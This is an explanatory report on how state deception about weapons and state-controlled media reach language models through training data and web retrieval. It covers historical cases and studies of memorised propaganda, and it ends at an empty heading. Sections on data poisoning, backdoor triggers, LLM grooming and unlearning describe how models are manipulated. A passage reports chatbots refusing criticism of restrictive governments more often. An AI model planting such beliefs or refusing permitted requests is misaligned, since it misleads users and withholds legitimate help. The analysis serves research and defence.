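# State deception about weapons as a source of false training data for language models

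## Denial, deception and the path from the web into a language model

Denial and deception is the military and intelligence term for misleading an adversary by hiding true information (denial) or supplying false information (deception). Governments use both to protect their weapons. Some of the false information goes into public statements, and from there into news archives, reference works and websites, where it stays long after it has served its purpose. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that developers gather from the web, and many also search the web while they answer. A false account of a weapon can reach them either way.

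### Deception, propaganda and error

Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, define denial as the attempt to block information from which an opponent could learn some truth, and deception as the effort to make an adversary believe something untrue. In practice the two go together. A government that wants its neighbour to believe a false missile range has to hide the real test data, or the neighbour will not believe the false figure for long. Godson and Wirtz call the false version a "cover story", and they list public statements, press articles and internet communications among the things a deceiving state must shape to fit it.

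*The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020), a history of American efforts to counter foreign deception, uses a wider definition that includes "true but tailored information" and names social media as one of the channels. A ministry that publishes only the longest of twenty test flights, flown with an unusually light warhead, deceives without lying. This report uses "planted claim" for any false or misleading statement deliberately put into the public record.

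The US Joint Chiefs of Staff write in their doctrine on military deception that deception can exaggerate or minimise a capability. An outsider who knows that a government deceives therefore still doesn't know whether its figures are too high or too low. The Joint Chiefs also advise planners to generally keep a very high ratio of truthful to deceptive signs, because this makes the story believable and lets the adversary verify parts of it. For example, a government might release real photographs of a real missile, state the launcher's number of axles correctly, and give one false figure. Someone who checked the other facts would be reassured.

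Propaganda works on the attitudes of a broad audience, and it can do so with true statements. The Joint Chiefs describe their own messages to foreign audiences as "generally truth based". The practical reason is that the sender wants those audiences to believe later messages too. Military deception contains falsehoods and has to convince only its target, a decision-maker who will then move forces or money. The two can overlap (Bruce counts public opinion among the things deception manipulates), but the difference matters for language models. Many reports usually contradict a false claim about a massacre or an election, but there may be none that contradict a false missile range, because the government that published it has also hidden the data that would disprove it. Most research on language models and state falsehoods concerns propaganda, so applying its results to deception about weapons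 requires accounting for this difference.

When a reporter converts nautical miles wrongly or an analyst misjudges a fuel tank from a photograph, the error is honest and nobody works to suppress the correction. Copying soon makes honest errors harder to distinguish from deception. A journalist who repeats a ministry's planted figure in good faith makes an honest error, but the printed sentence looks the same whether the falsehood was deliberate or not. Deceivers can also be misled by their own false claims, so the Joint Chiefs tell commanders to isolate the information that their deceptions generate to keep their own staffs from taking it for fact.

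### One false number, from parade to chatbot

A hypothetical missile, the Tarn, can fly 1,400 kilometres. Its government wants a neighbour to think the missile can reach the neighbour's capital, 1,900 kilometres away, so it announces a range of 2,000 kilometres. For the denial half of the operation, it encrypts the data the missile radios back in flight and closes the test site to foreigners.

News agencies report the figure "according to the ministry". A week later a newspaper drops the attribution and writes of "the Tarn, which has a range of 2,000 kilometres". Other sites copy the sentence, a weapons database enters the number in a table with no column for the source, and an encyclopedia article cites the newspaper. After a year about 300 pages carry the figure, all based on one announcement, and a reader who counts sources will think the figure is well established.

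Then a crawler, a program that follows links, saves the pages. Model developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put Common Crawl's share at 97 percent of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open training set, and at 100 percent for two others, DCLM and FineWeb. They caution that the major AI laboratories may crawl and filter differently.

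Filtering comes next, because most of a raw crawl is of little use for training. In the Dolma 3 process that Graf and colleagues reconstructed, software first extracts the plain text, removing menus and other boilerplate. Rules then discard pages that are on a blocklist, are the wrong length or are full of symbols or repetition. A language detector keeps the English pages, and a classifier scores them for quality. Developers typically train such classifiers on proxies for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. None of these steps checks whether the range given for the Tarn is correct. An encyclopedia article with the wrong figure scores as well as one with the right figure, and a filter for duplicate documents will not catch 300 pages that give the same number in different words.

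The surviving text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that together turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word. At each step, the training program computes the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Suppose the text runs "the Tarn has a range of" and the next item is "2,000". If the model gave that figure a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6; at a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69. Many differently worded passages with the same figure push its probability up. Five technical papers with an estimate of 1,400 would lower it, but denial has left no one able to write them. The loss measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, so training favors true statements only to the extent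 that people wrote them.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning, a later and much smaller stage, teaches it to do so from examples of requests and good replies. Hardly any of those examples will concern the Tarn, so if the tuned model gives the figure, it learned it in pretraining. Tuning can also weaken what a model learned in pretraining, as Graf and colleagues found with planted preferences for one company over another. Tuning adds the manner of a helpful answer. When a user asks how far the Tarn can fly, the model replies that its range is about 2,000 kilometres, without mentioning a ministry, a parade or a date.

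### The second path

Retrieval means searching the web or a document store while answering. The system turns the user's question into a search query, fetches a few pages, and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model answers from those passages, and its weights don't change. The Tarn's false range can therefore reach a user within hours of the parade, whereas reaching one through the weights requires a crawl and a training run first. The user often also gets a link showing where the number came from.

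The same wrong answer can come from training or from retrieval, so an investigator has to determine which. One way is to ask again with search switched off. If the model still gives the wrong figure of 2,000, the number is in the weights. A claim newer than the model's last training text can only have come through retrieval.

Search is weakest in a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that unreliable sources dominate. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a military example. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that the attack had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's defence command said that it had no such instructor, yet several chatbots repeated the story as fact. Hansen did not exist, so the only accounts of him came from the people who invented him. The story was wartime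 propaganda and did not concern a weapon's performance, but a successful denial operation deliberately creates the same lack of reliable material about a weapon.

### Why a claim in the weights is harder to remove

An operator who distrusts a retrieved source can block it within minutes, and the next answer will not use it. The same claim may still come in from other sources. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which audits chatbots and sells a product for filtering out such sources. In its May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other outlets. The Tarn would be a worse case, because its false range appears in respectable newspapers and an encyclopedia that no operator would want to block.

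The weights that produce "2,000" for the Tarn also serve the model's grammar, its geography and everything else it can do, so there is no separate entry to delete. Researchers call attempts to remove what a model has learned "machine unlearning", and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to restrict the term to one strict meaning. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch on the same data without the documents to be forgotten. The sure way to get such a model is to retrain from scratch without those documents, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes as exact unlearning. According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), this is prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters.

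Methods that take less computation train the model to refuse the question, lower the probability of the unwanted answer, overwrite it with another, or filter the output. Yoon and colleagues accept that these methods are useful but deny that they remove the text's influence. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested how easily such forgetting can be reversed. One of their methods trains an open model, Yi-6B, in reverse on the text to be forgotten while keeping its other behaviour roughly unchanged. Accuracy on that text fell from 78.9 percent to between 66 and 71 percent, depending on the settings. One brief round of further training on the same text brought it back to about 77 percent, and training on unrelated text also restored it, more slowly. They found one case of forgetting that seemed irreversible and did no wider damage, so removal may be possible. They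 tested scientific abstracts and program code, not planted claims. A planted claim is probably harder to remove permanently, because its pages are still online and the next round of training on web text can teach it again.

Deciding what to remove is also difficult. The strict definition needs an exact list of documents. For the Tarn, that list would include the 300 pages, and arguably every map of the cities within its reach and every article about the neighbour's need for missile defences. Yoon and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a harmless fact. They ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital. Similarly, a model that no longer produces "2,000" might still tell a user that the neighbour's capital is in range.

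A developer may not need to truly remove a single known falsehood from a model, since overwriting the model's answer would serve most users well enough. But somebody has to know that the claim is false and what should replace it. Fact-checkers can often provide that knowledge for public events, but perhaps only the Tarn's own government and a few foreign intelligence services could provide it for the Tarn.

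### Poisoning, grooming and accident

Data poisoning means putting material into training data in order to change what a model does. By that definition, the Tarn's government did not poison any data, because it meant to deceive a neighbour's generals and any effect on a chatbot was accidental. NIST regards poisoning as difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The real cases it lists, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and Gmail's spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from new input after release. Graf and colleagues think poisoning is open to more people than that, since anyone who can post comments on web pages has some indirect influence over what a crawler collects.

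Much of the experimental work concerns backdoors, which are poisoned behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters. The Tarn's false range would be an implanted belief, a false claim that a model treats as true without any trigger because its training text contained it. Results about backdoors do not transfer directly to implanted beliefs. An attacker can pick a trigger that occurs nowhere else in the training text, so nothing competes with it, whereas an implanted belief has to compete with every true statement on the same subject. For a weapon, the number of such statements depends on how well denial has worked.

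LLM grooming is the practice of deliberately publishing material in bulk so that language models learn or retrieve it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) credits the term to the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that has warned that the Pravda network's articles are likely to flood training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes grooming only in terms of training data. That definition is too narrow for this report, because a thousand new pages can fill the search results a model retrieves without changing its weights.

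### Three disputes

People who study these systems disagree about whether planted material has changed the models that the public uses. The American Sunlight Project thinks it likely, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy states it as fact. Others attribute most of the false answers to web search and missing coverage. A chatbot's wrong answer is not enough to show which explanation is right.

People also disagree about what a model should say. Suppose a foreign institute does publish an estimate of 1,400 kilometres for the Tarn's range. The range is then a disputed fact, meaning a factual question on which public sources disagree and which public evidence does not settle. The model could give the official figure, the estimate, or both with their origins, or it could decline to answer. Repeating the ministry's figure would help the ministry deceive people, but a model that distrusted every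 government figure would reject many true ones.

A language model could also attach a probability to each figure. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often the claims are true. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 in 100 of the claims it makes with 70 percent confidence are right. Checking this requires a record of which claims were right. The Tarn's real range may come out in thirty years, when an archive opens, or never, and researchers have yet to agree on whether anyone can test a model's confidence about it before then.

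## What past deceptions about weapons left in the public record

The Tarn is invented, but several real deceptions about weapons have come to light. The news stories, official reports and histories about them are the kind of web text that model developers collect. Nobody in the cases below tested a language model, so they are evidence about the available training text but don't show what a model learns from it. They concern weapons and military secrets rather than propaganda in general.

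### The Homing Overlay Experiment

American missile defence before the 1980s relied on interceptors with nuclear warheads, because nobody could steer an interceptor accurately enough to destroy its target without a nuclear blast. The Army's Homing Overlay Experiment tried to destroy a warhead in space by colliding with it. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), a short history by the Army missile defence command's SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office, describes the set-up. The Army launched a mock warhead from California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, some 4,500 miles away, and launched the interceptor from the atoll about twenty minutes later. An infrared sensor picked out the target and a computer steered the interceptor, which opened a net of spokes 13 feet across just before impact.

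The Army flew four of these tests in 1983 and 1984. The first three interceptors missed, two because of hardware faults and one reportedly because of a software error, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kinetic Energy Kill for Ballistic Missile Defense* (2007). The fourth hit its target on 10 June 1984. President Reagan had already announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research programme the press called Star Wars, and SDI officials took the single hit as evidence that interception without nuclear weapons was promising.

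The Army also planned to make near misses look like hits, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a review of the records by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office. The target carried explosives and sensors so that it would blow up even if the interceptor flew past, the Associated Press reported in *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994), published in Stars and Stripes. Officials hoped to change Soviet beliefs about American missile defence, affect arms control talks and influence Soviet spending on countermeasures. Observers would have seen a real explosion, and reporters could have described it in good faith.

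The plan covered the first two tests, but both interceptors missed by too much for an explosion to look like a hit. The Defense Department dropped the plan before the third test and never told Congress about it.

The first public account appeared in August 1993, nine years after the hit, and attributed the deception to the wrong test. The New York Times quoted four unnamed former officials who said the project had rigged the successful fourth flight. Reeves (1993), in *Star Wars 'fake' fooled the world*, relayed the most specific charge, from a project scientist who said the team had put a beacon on the target and a receiver on the interceptor. "The hit looked beautiful, so Congress did not ask questions," the scientist said. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* added the claim that false information meant for the Kremlin had also reached Congress and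 helped win money for the programme. One officer said the deception "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" and that people had used it improperly.

Former officials denied it. In a Christian Science Monitor opinion piece that September, *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, they argued that the interceptor carried no receiver and that the beacon's signal was too weak and of the wrong type to guide it. A radio-guided interceptor would have needed a different guidance system that worked perfectly on its first flight. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary at the time of the tests, said there had been no reason to deceive Moscow, since "they knew what we were doing". Serving Army officers also denied rigging the test but, Aviation Week (1993) reported, acknowledged that people could have misread some of their actions.

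The Independent's *Test inquiry* (1993) reported that Les Aspin, then defence secretary, ordered an inquiry within days. Senator David Pryor also asked GAO to investigate. In July 1994 GAO concluded that the interceptor and the target had collided in the fourth test, that the collision and not an explosive charge had destroyed the target, and that the interceptor's own infrared sensor had guided it. The target did carry the radar beacon the scientist described, but the beacon was there so that people on the ground could track the flight, and the interceptor had no receiver for it. GAO also found a plan to deceive Moscow, which casts doubt on Weinberger's remark about Moscow.

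GAO also reported that the team had made the target easier to see by more than doubling its infrared signature compared with the realistic one in the original plan. GAO considered this reasonable because the engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform. It found that the Army and the Defense Department had not misrepresented the result, but they had not told Congress about the brighter target.

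It is therefore settled that the plan existed and that Congress did not know about it. The fourth hit was real, according to all the evidence that GAO examined. Whether the brighter target was itself a deception is still disputed. Pryor told the New York Times that he still saw it as part of a pattern. His view is compatible with a real collision, because hitting an artificially bright target is weaker evidence of a working defence than Congress would have assumed.

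People also disagree about whether any of this fooled the Soviet Union. In 1993, the officials claimed that the deception had helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, used the papers of a senior Soviet defence adviser and found a much smaller effect. Soon after Reagan's announcement, a Soviet commission judged that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In July 1985 the leadership did approve two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, but most of their projects had begun earlier, and the defence industry had its own reasons to promote them. Podvig studied SDI as a whole, so his documents cannot rule out that the missile tests had some influence, but they make the figure of tens of billions hard to believe.

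### What became of the correction

Commentators repeated the rigging claim as fact before GAO reported its findings. Tirman (1993) did so in *A Big Hoax to Match a Big Lie*, within days of the New York Times story. So did *Reagan's Strategic Deception Initiative*, a second Christian Science Monitor opinion piece, published in the same month as the one that urged readers to wait. *SDI* (1993), an article in Arms Control Today, called the rigging a recent revelation. A US government index of scientific literature still carries the article's abstract with no note of what GAO found eight months later.

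Later writers blended the versions. According to *historic blunders*, a piece in the British education magazine Tes, the Army rigged the 1984 test so that the target would blow up whether or not anything hit it. This account moves the explosives from the plan for the 1983 flights to the 1984 flight, which succeeded. The Army's own history, from the SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office, errs in the other direction. It quotes the finding that the experiment "was not rigged" and complains that the press barely reported it, but leaves out the deception plan. Someone who read only that page would conclude that a newspaper had invented the whole affair.

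Coverage of the correction is also flawed. According to GAO, the Defense Department dropped the plan before the third test, but the Associated Press reported that the interceptors missed by too much in three tests and that officials abandoned the plan in 1984. A crawler would collect the machine-read text of that newspaper page, in which two columns have run together, so the sentence on the deception programme breaks off into one about the accusations of 1993.

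A model would have to learn about the test from this material. The claims "the Army faked it" and "the charge was false" are both short and easy to find. An accurate account takes several sentences, because it has to explain that there was a deception plan for two earlier flights, that the hit was real, that the target had been brightened, and that nobody told Congress.

### Flying saucers as cover

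In the 1980s an Air Force colonel gave the owner of a bar near Area 51, a secret test site in Nevada, photographs of what looked like flying saucers, and the owner put them on the wall. The colonel admitted to Pentagon investigators in 2023 that he had doctored the photographs, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America's UFO Mythology* (2025). The Air Force was developing stealth aircraft at the site, including the F-117, and wanted anyone who glimpsed one to think of aliens.

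The investigators worked for the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 on orders from Congress to examine UFO reports. They also learned that for decades, certain new commanders of the Air Force's most secret programmes had been given a picture of a saucer-shaped "antigravity maneuvering vehicle" at their induction. Their superiors told them that they were joining a project called Yankee Blue, which was trying to copy the craft's technology, and that they must never mention it. The project did not exist. An official told the director of national intelligence that the practice had involved "hundreds and hundreds of people", many of whom never learned the truth. In the spring of 2023, the defence secretary's office ordered the Air Force to stop.

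Nobody has established what Yankee Blue was for. The Journal mentions hazing, a loyalty test and deliberate deception as possibilities. In an interview transcribed on a sceptics' forum, in *Yankee Blue*, a speaker called it a training aid for the clerks who administer secret programmes, complete with correct security markings, that later "went rogue". The Black Vault, a website that collects government files, requested the briefing materials prepared for the director of national intelligence on the subject, and the Pentagon replied that it could not find any. If the colonel's confession is true, the photographs are a clear case of military deception. Yankee Blue may have begun as something else, but it still produced mistaken witnesses, men with real clearances who sincerely believed in a secret alien programme.

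AARO's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024) found no empirical evidence that the government or private companies had ever copied alien technology. It traced many of the claims to real secret programmes that witnesses had misunderstood. It also exposed as a forgery a supposed 1961 intelligence estimate about UFOs that circulates online. But the report left out the doctored photographs and Yankee Blue. The Journal found that the Pentagon had withheld key facts to protect secrets and avoid embarrassment, and that the Air Force had pushed for some of the omissions. A Pentagon spokeswoman said that the investigation had not been complete and promised the material in a second volume later in 2025. In May 2026, the UAP Records Archive's *AARO Reports Landing*, a private index of such documents, listed only the first volume on AARO's reports page.

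In its 2024 report, AARO wrote that it had found no evidence of any "authentic" nondisclosure agreement about UFOs. The official who briefed the director of national intelligence explained that the officers inducted into Yankee Blue had signed nondisclosure agreements, but for a programme that did not exist. AARO's statement can therefore be literally true and still mislead readers about why so many officers remember signing.

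Secrecy can also create a false belief without any planted claim. In 1967 Robert Salas, an Air Force captain, was in charge of ten nuclear missiles from a bunker in Montana. Guards reported a glowing oval over the gate, and all ten missiles shut down. According to the Journal, AARO's explanation is that the Air Force was testing whether an electromagnetic pulse would disable its missiles, using a generator that glowed on a platform 60 feet up. The Air Force didn't tell the crews about the test because the result would have been valuable to the Soviet Union, and it ordered Salas never to discuss the incident. Salas still believes that aliens intervened. He and other witnesses began to publish their accounts in the 1990s, decades before anyone offered the public another explanation.

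In the 1950s and 1960s the Air Force had told the opposite kind of falsehood. The U-2 spy plane flew higher than most people thought possible, and people who saw it reported UFOs. Gerald Haines, in *CIA's Role in the Study of UFOs* (1997), a history published by the CIA, writes that Air Force investigators who knew about the flights explained the sightings away as ice crystals or temperature inversions. IBTimes UK's *UFO Expert Mark Rodeghier Questions Air Force Secrecy* (2026) shows that the episode still figures in arguments about what the government hides. To protect secret aircraft, officials sometimes encouraged belief in flying saucers and sometimes discouraged it with explanations they knew to be wrong. Trusting the official account as the sober one would fail in the U-2 case, and treating it as a cover-up of aliens would fail in both.

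The Pentagon added to this record in November 2026, when it released its eighth batch of UFO files, including a 1952 CIA report on hundreds of saucer sightings (Richardson, 2026, *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files*). The documents may be genuine, but people can easily cite a file about reported sightings as evidence of what was there.

### Soviet bombers and Iraqi weapons

American officials have also been deceived. At an air display in Moscow in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 of a new heavy jet bomber, the M-4, which NATO called the Bison. According to most histories, ten aircraft flew past, turned out of sight and returned with eight more. American intelligence analysts combined such sightings with guesses about factory output and forecast well over 500 Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960. The Soviet Union turned out to have fewer than 200. In the meantime,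 newspapers and senators had warned of a "bomber gap", and in 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about 900 million dollars more than President Eisenhower had requested.

*The CIA and the U-2 Program* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1998) describes how the government began to learn that its estimates of Soviet bombers were too high. In July 1956 the first U-2 flights over the Soviet Union photographed nine bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. Eisenhower could not publish the pictures without revealing the U-2. American secrecy therefore protected a Soviet exaggeration, and the public debate continued with inflated numbers after the White House had good reason to doubt them.

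Iraq's case is more complicated because its government first lied about its weapons and later told the truth. After the Gulf War of 1991, it concealed chemical and biological weapons programmes from United Nations inspectors. That year it also secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons and kept poor records, so it could not later prove that it had destroyed them. In late 2002 it declared that it had no such weapons, which was essentially correct, but American and British intelligence did not believe it. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the American agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

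Historians still disagree about how far Saddam Hussein wanted others to doubt that Iraq had disarmed. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that he had valued the ambiguity because it deterred Iran. He said something similar to the FBI agent who questioned him in prison that year. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) uses Iraqi records and interviews to argue that bluffing explains less than people think. She says the regime did try to show that it had disarmed, but each honest disclosure exposed earlier lies, and officials who feared for their own safety kept hiding things. The two explanations are partly compatible. Either way, the result was thousands of confident articles from 2002 and 2003 about weapons that did not exist, many of them citing the intelligence services of democratic governments.

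### How these records differ from propaganda

Except for the bar in Nevada, these falsehoods came through channels that people had good reason to trust. The Homing Overlay Experiment was a real Army test, the American estimates of Soviet bombers came from professional analysts, and the Yankee Blue briefings carried official authority. Blocking disreputable sites partly works against propaganda networks such as Pravda, but it would have removed hardly any of the text described here, because so much of it is honest reporting of what officials said or observers saw.

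A propagandist also depends on repetition, whereas a military deceiver may need to stage only one event. The Moscow display lasted an afternoon, and other people repeated the false claim it suggested. Some deceptions need no public text. For over two decades, the FBI had an Army sergeant pass Soviet intelligence thousands of documents about a nerve gas that the United States thought could not be made into a usable weapon. Such an operation might leave nothing in the newspapers for a model to learn from until someone writes its history.

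Very few people knew the truth in each case, and those who did had signed secrecy agreements, feared punishment or were part of the operation. Several Iraqi generals learned only shortly before the invasion that their country had no chemical weapons to use. This explains why the first corrections are often unreliable. The men who spoke to the New York Times in 1993 stayed anonymous, so nobody could question them in public, and they correctly said there had been a deception but named the wrong test.

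A better account took about two years after the invasion in Iraq's case, ten years for the missile test, and around forty for the photographs from the bar. Some questions, such as the yield of India's 1998 nuclear test, are still open. Corrections often come from the institution that deceived or from people who depend on its files. GAO had to rely on the military's test data, and AARO is part of the Pentagon. That doesn't make their findings wrong, but readers who already distrust the Pentagon have little reason to accept them.

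The Army's historians believe that corrections of the missile test story never became as common as copies of it. The surviving articles are consistent with this, but nobody has counted the copies and corrections. A correction can also lose its caveats when others repeat it. The Journal wrote that investigators were still trying to find out whether local officers or a central programme had spread the UFO stories. Two days later, Semafor's *Pentagon fueled UFO rumors for decades, WSJ reports* (2025) described this as "sprawling disinformation campaigns".

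The damage these deceptions did at home is better documented than the damage they did to the enemy. Congress paid for missile defence research without knowing that the Army had planned to fake a hit. AARO spent time investigating rumours that Air Force officers had started. Its published report left out this explanation, and members of Congress took the gaps as further proof of a cover-up. The Soviet display helped persuade the United States to buy more bombers, which was almost certainly not what the Soviets intended.

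All these deceptions are known because a plan lapsed, an officer confessed, an aircraft took photographs or an army occupied the country. They are a biased sample because they exclude the deceptions that still work.

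## The case that state-planted text already shapes models

Past deceptions left false text in the archives that model developers draw on. Researchers who have tried to show that models learn from state-planted text have mostly studied propaganda about leaders, political systems and borders. The only weapons claim in their evidence is a Russian story about biological laboratories in Ukraine.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that a government that controls its press already influences foreign AI systems it neither owns nor regulates. Such a government tells newspapers what to print and censors much of what would contradict them. State-controlled media rarely charge readers, so crawlers can collect their articles freely, while major independent newspapers are making their work harder to collect and some are suing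 AI companies for using it. A model that learns from the resulting mix of text gives users the government's account with no sign of where it came from, which Waight and colleagues call laundering. The figure for the Tarn's range lost its attribution in the same way between the ministry and the chatbot.

They think the influence has so far been unintentional, but they worry that governments will notice it and start publishing with language models in mind. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) more bluntly tells readers to expect their chatbots to "parrot propaganda".

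### Scripted news in the training data

China suits this argument because researchers can identify articles that its government wrote. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as news. In earlier work, some of the same researchers identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that came from such scripts. For the new paper they added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping.

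In the first of their six studies, the team looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training set built from Common Crawl that contains about 190 million Chinese documents. They counted each sequence of five consecutive words in every document, then compared the counts *a* and *b* of two documents by cosine similarity, Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² · √Σ*bᵢ*²), which is 0 if the documents share no sequence and 1 if they are identical. For example, two articles with 400 different sequences each, 80 of them in common, score 80/400, or 0.2. The team treated any pair that scored at least 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 percent of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

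About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. That is roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the average rate, but pages that mention political leaders or institutions matched at rates between 3 and 24 percent, depending on the name.

Most of the matched pages share passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, and these passages are often stock official phrases that people repeat all over the Chinese internet. The 1.64 percent is therefore a better measure of how far official wording has spread than of how many state articles the training set contains. Only 12 percent of the matched pages come from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked every state outlet would still collect most of them.

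CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose what they train on, so the second study tested their models for memorised phrases. The team used a statistical procedure to pick 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish the state text from other Chinese web pages, and 1,000 that are typical of the other pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and took its most probable continuation. They counted the phrase as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one meant changing fewer than about 40 percent of the characters. Depending on the model, between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases counted as memorised, at least as high a rate as for the phrases typical of other pages.

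A model might complete a set phrase by guessing, without having trained on the articles. To test this, the team checked how each opening continues in a sample of ordinary Chinese web text. Only 6 percent of the state openings always had the same ending, against 44 percent of the ordinary ones, so the state phrases were harder to guess. The models had therefore probably trained on the state text or copies of it. But many of the memorised examples are party formulas, such as a line about taking Xi Jinping's thought as a guide, and a model's ability to finish a slogan doesn't show that it would assert the slogan's content when answering a question.

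### From training text to answers

In the third study, the team trained models on such text to test whether it changes their answers. They started from Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers matched to the scripted news by topic and year, and web pages from CulturaX with little or no overlap with the state text. Every version then received the same instruction tuning, mostly in English, and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a version without the extra pretraining. After pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean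 no change.

For example, when the team asked whether China is an autocracy, the original version answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The version trained on unscripted news answered that China is not an autocracy but has a hybrid system, and the version trained on web pages still answered that it is an autocratic state.

All three sets made the answers more favourable overall, scripted news most of all. Part of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text of any kind, much of it written under censorship.

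An anonymous reviewer for Nature objected that this experiment does not resemble commercial training, in which state text is a small part of the data. Waight and colleagues agreed that the experiment is only suggestive, because nobody outside the companies can rerun commercial training. But they replied that state text makes up a large part of the training data on sensitive subjects, and that the model had still gone through instruction tuning after learning the state text. They had added that text at the end of pretraining, however, and they accept that models retain late material better. The effect also shrank when they did the instruction tuning in Chinese, so a company that tunes its models thoroughly in Chinese might remove some of it.

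The fourth study looked for the same pattern in commercial models. If state text shapes a model's answers more in Chinese than in English, a question about China should get a more favourable answer in Chinese. The team put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers to hide which language each came from. Nine research assistants, asked to pick the more favourable answer in each pair, chose the one from the Chinese prompt 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for questions about other countries. With a larger set of questions and a language model as judge, the rate was 69 percent for Claude Sonnet, 73 for GPT-3.5, 84 for GPT-4o and 88 for Claude Opus.

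The reviewer found this unsurprising, since models reflect their training data. The team answered that the effect could easily have disappeared, because models use many of the same weights for all languages and American companies tune theirs towards values unlikely to favour authoritarian governments. Direct control of a company still affects a model much more than control of the press does. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o on 99 percent of the questions about China.

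The fifth study used questions that people had really asked, 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All were about Xi or the Communist Party. The gap between the languages persisted in every model. Such questions are uncommon, though. The team estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the Chinese conversations in the collection concerned Chinese politics, and that the user wanted information or an opinion in fewer than a third of those.

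The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. The government of such a country has an unusually good chance of dominating what people write in that language. The team asked four models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the models answered more favourably in its language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, this difference was absent or reversed.

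Waight and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across countries cannot establish the cause. People in an unfree country may praise its government out of fear or conviction, without being told to by an editor. The team did rule out one simple explanation, that some languages produce more favorable answers in general. When they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, the pattern mostly disappeared.

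Instruction tuning is another possible cause. Alongside the Nature paper, Fortune (2026) reported a finding by Meta's Oversight Board about chatbots from four American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. When users asked for criticism of a government, the models refused more than twice as often if that government restricts political speech. Such caution could make a model mild about Beijing in general, but it would explain a gap between Chinese and English answers only if the model were also more cautious in Chinese.

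The team ran the audits between late 2023 and early 2025, so the models were old by the time the paper appeared. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with models that were current in 2026. Despite two years of safety work and better training, every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, less press freedom went with more favourable answers, with a correlation of −0.89. The newer models also completed a much larger share of the state phrases. The repeat did not include the pretraining experiment, so the evidence about cause still comes from small, older models.

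Waight and colleagues say that each study on its own has other possible explanations, some of them harmless, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

### A false weapons claim, recalled almost word for word

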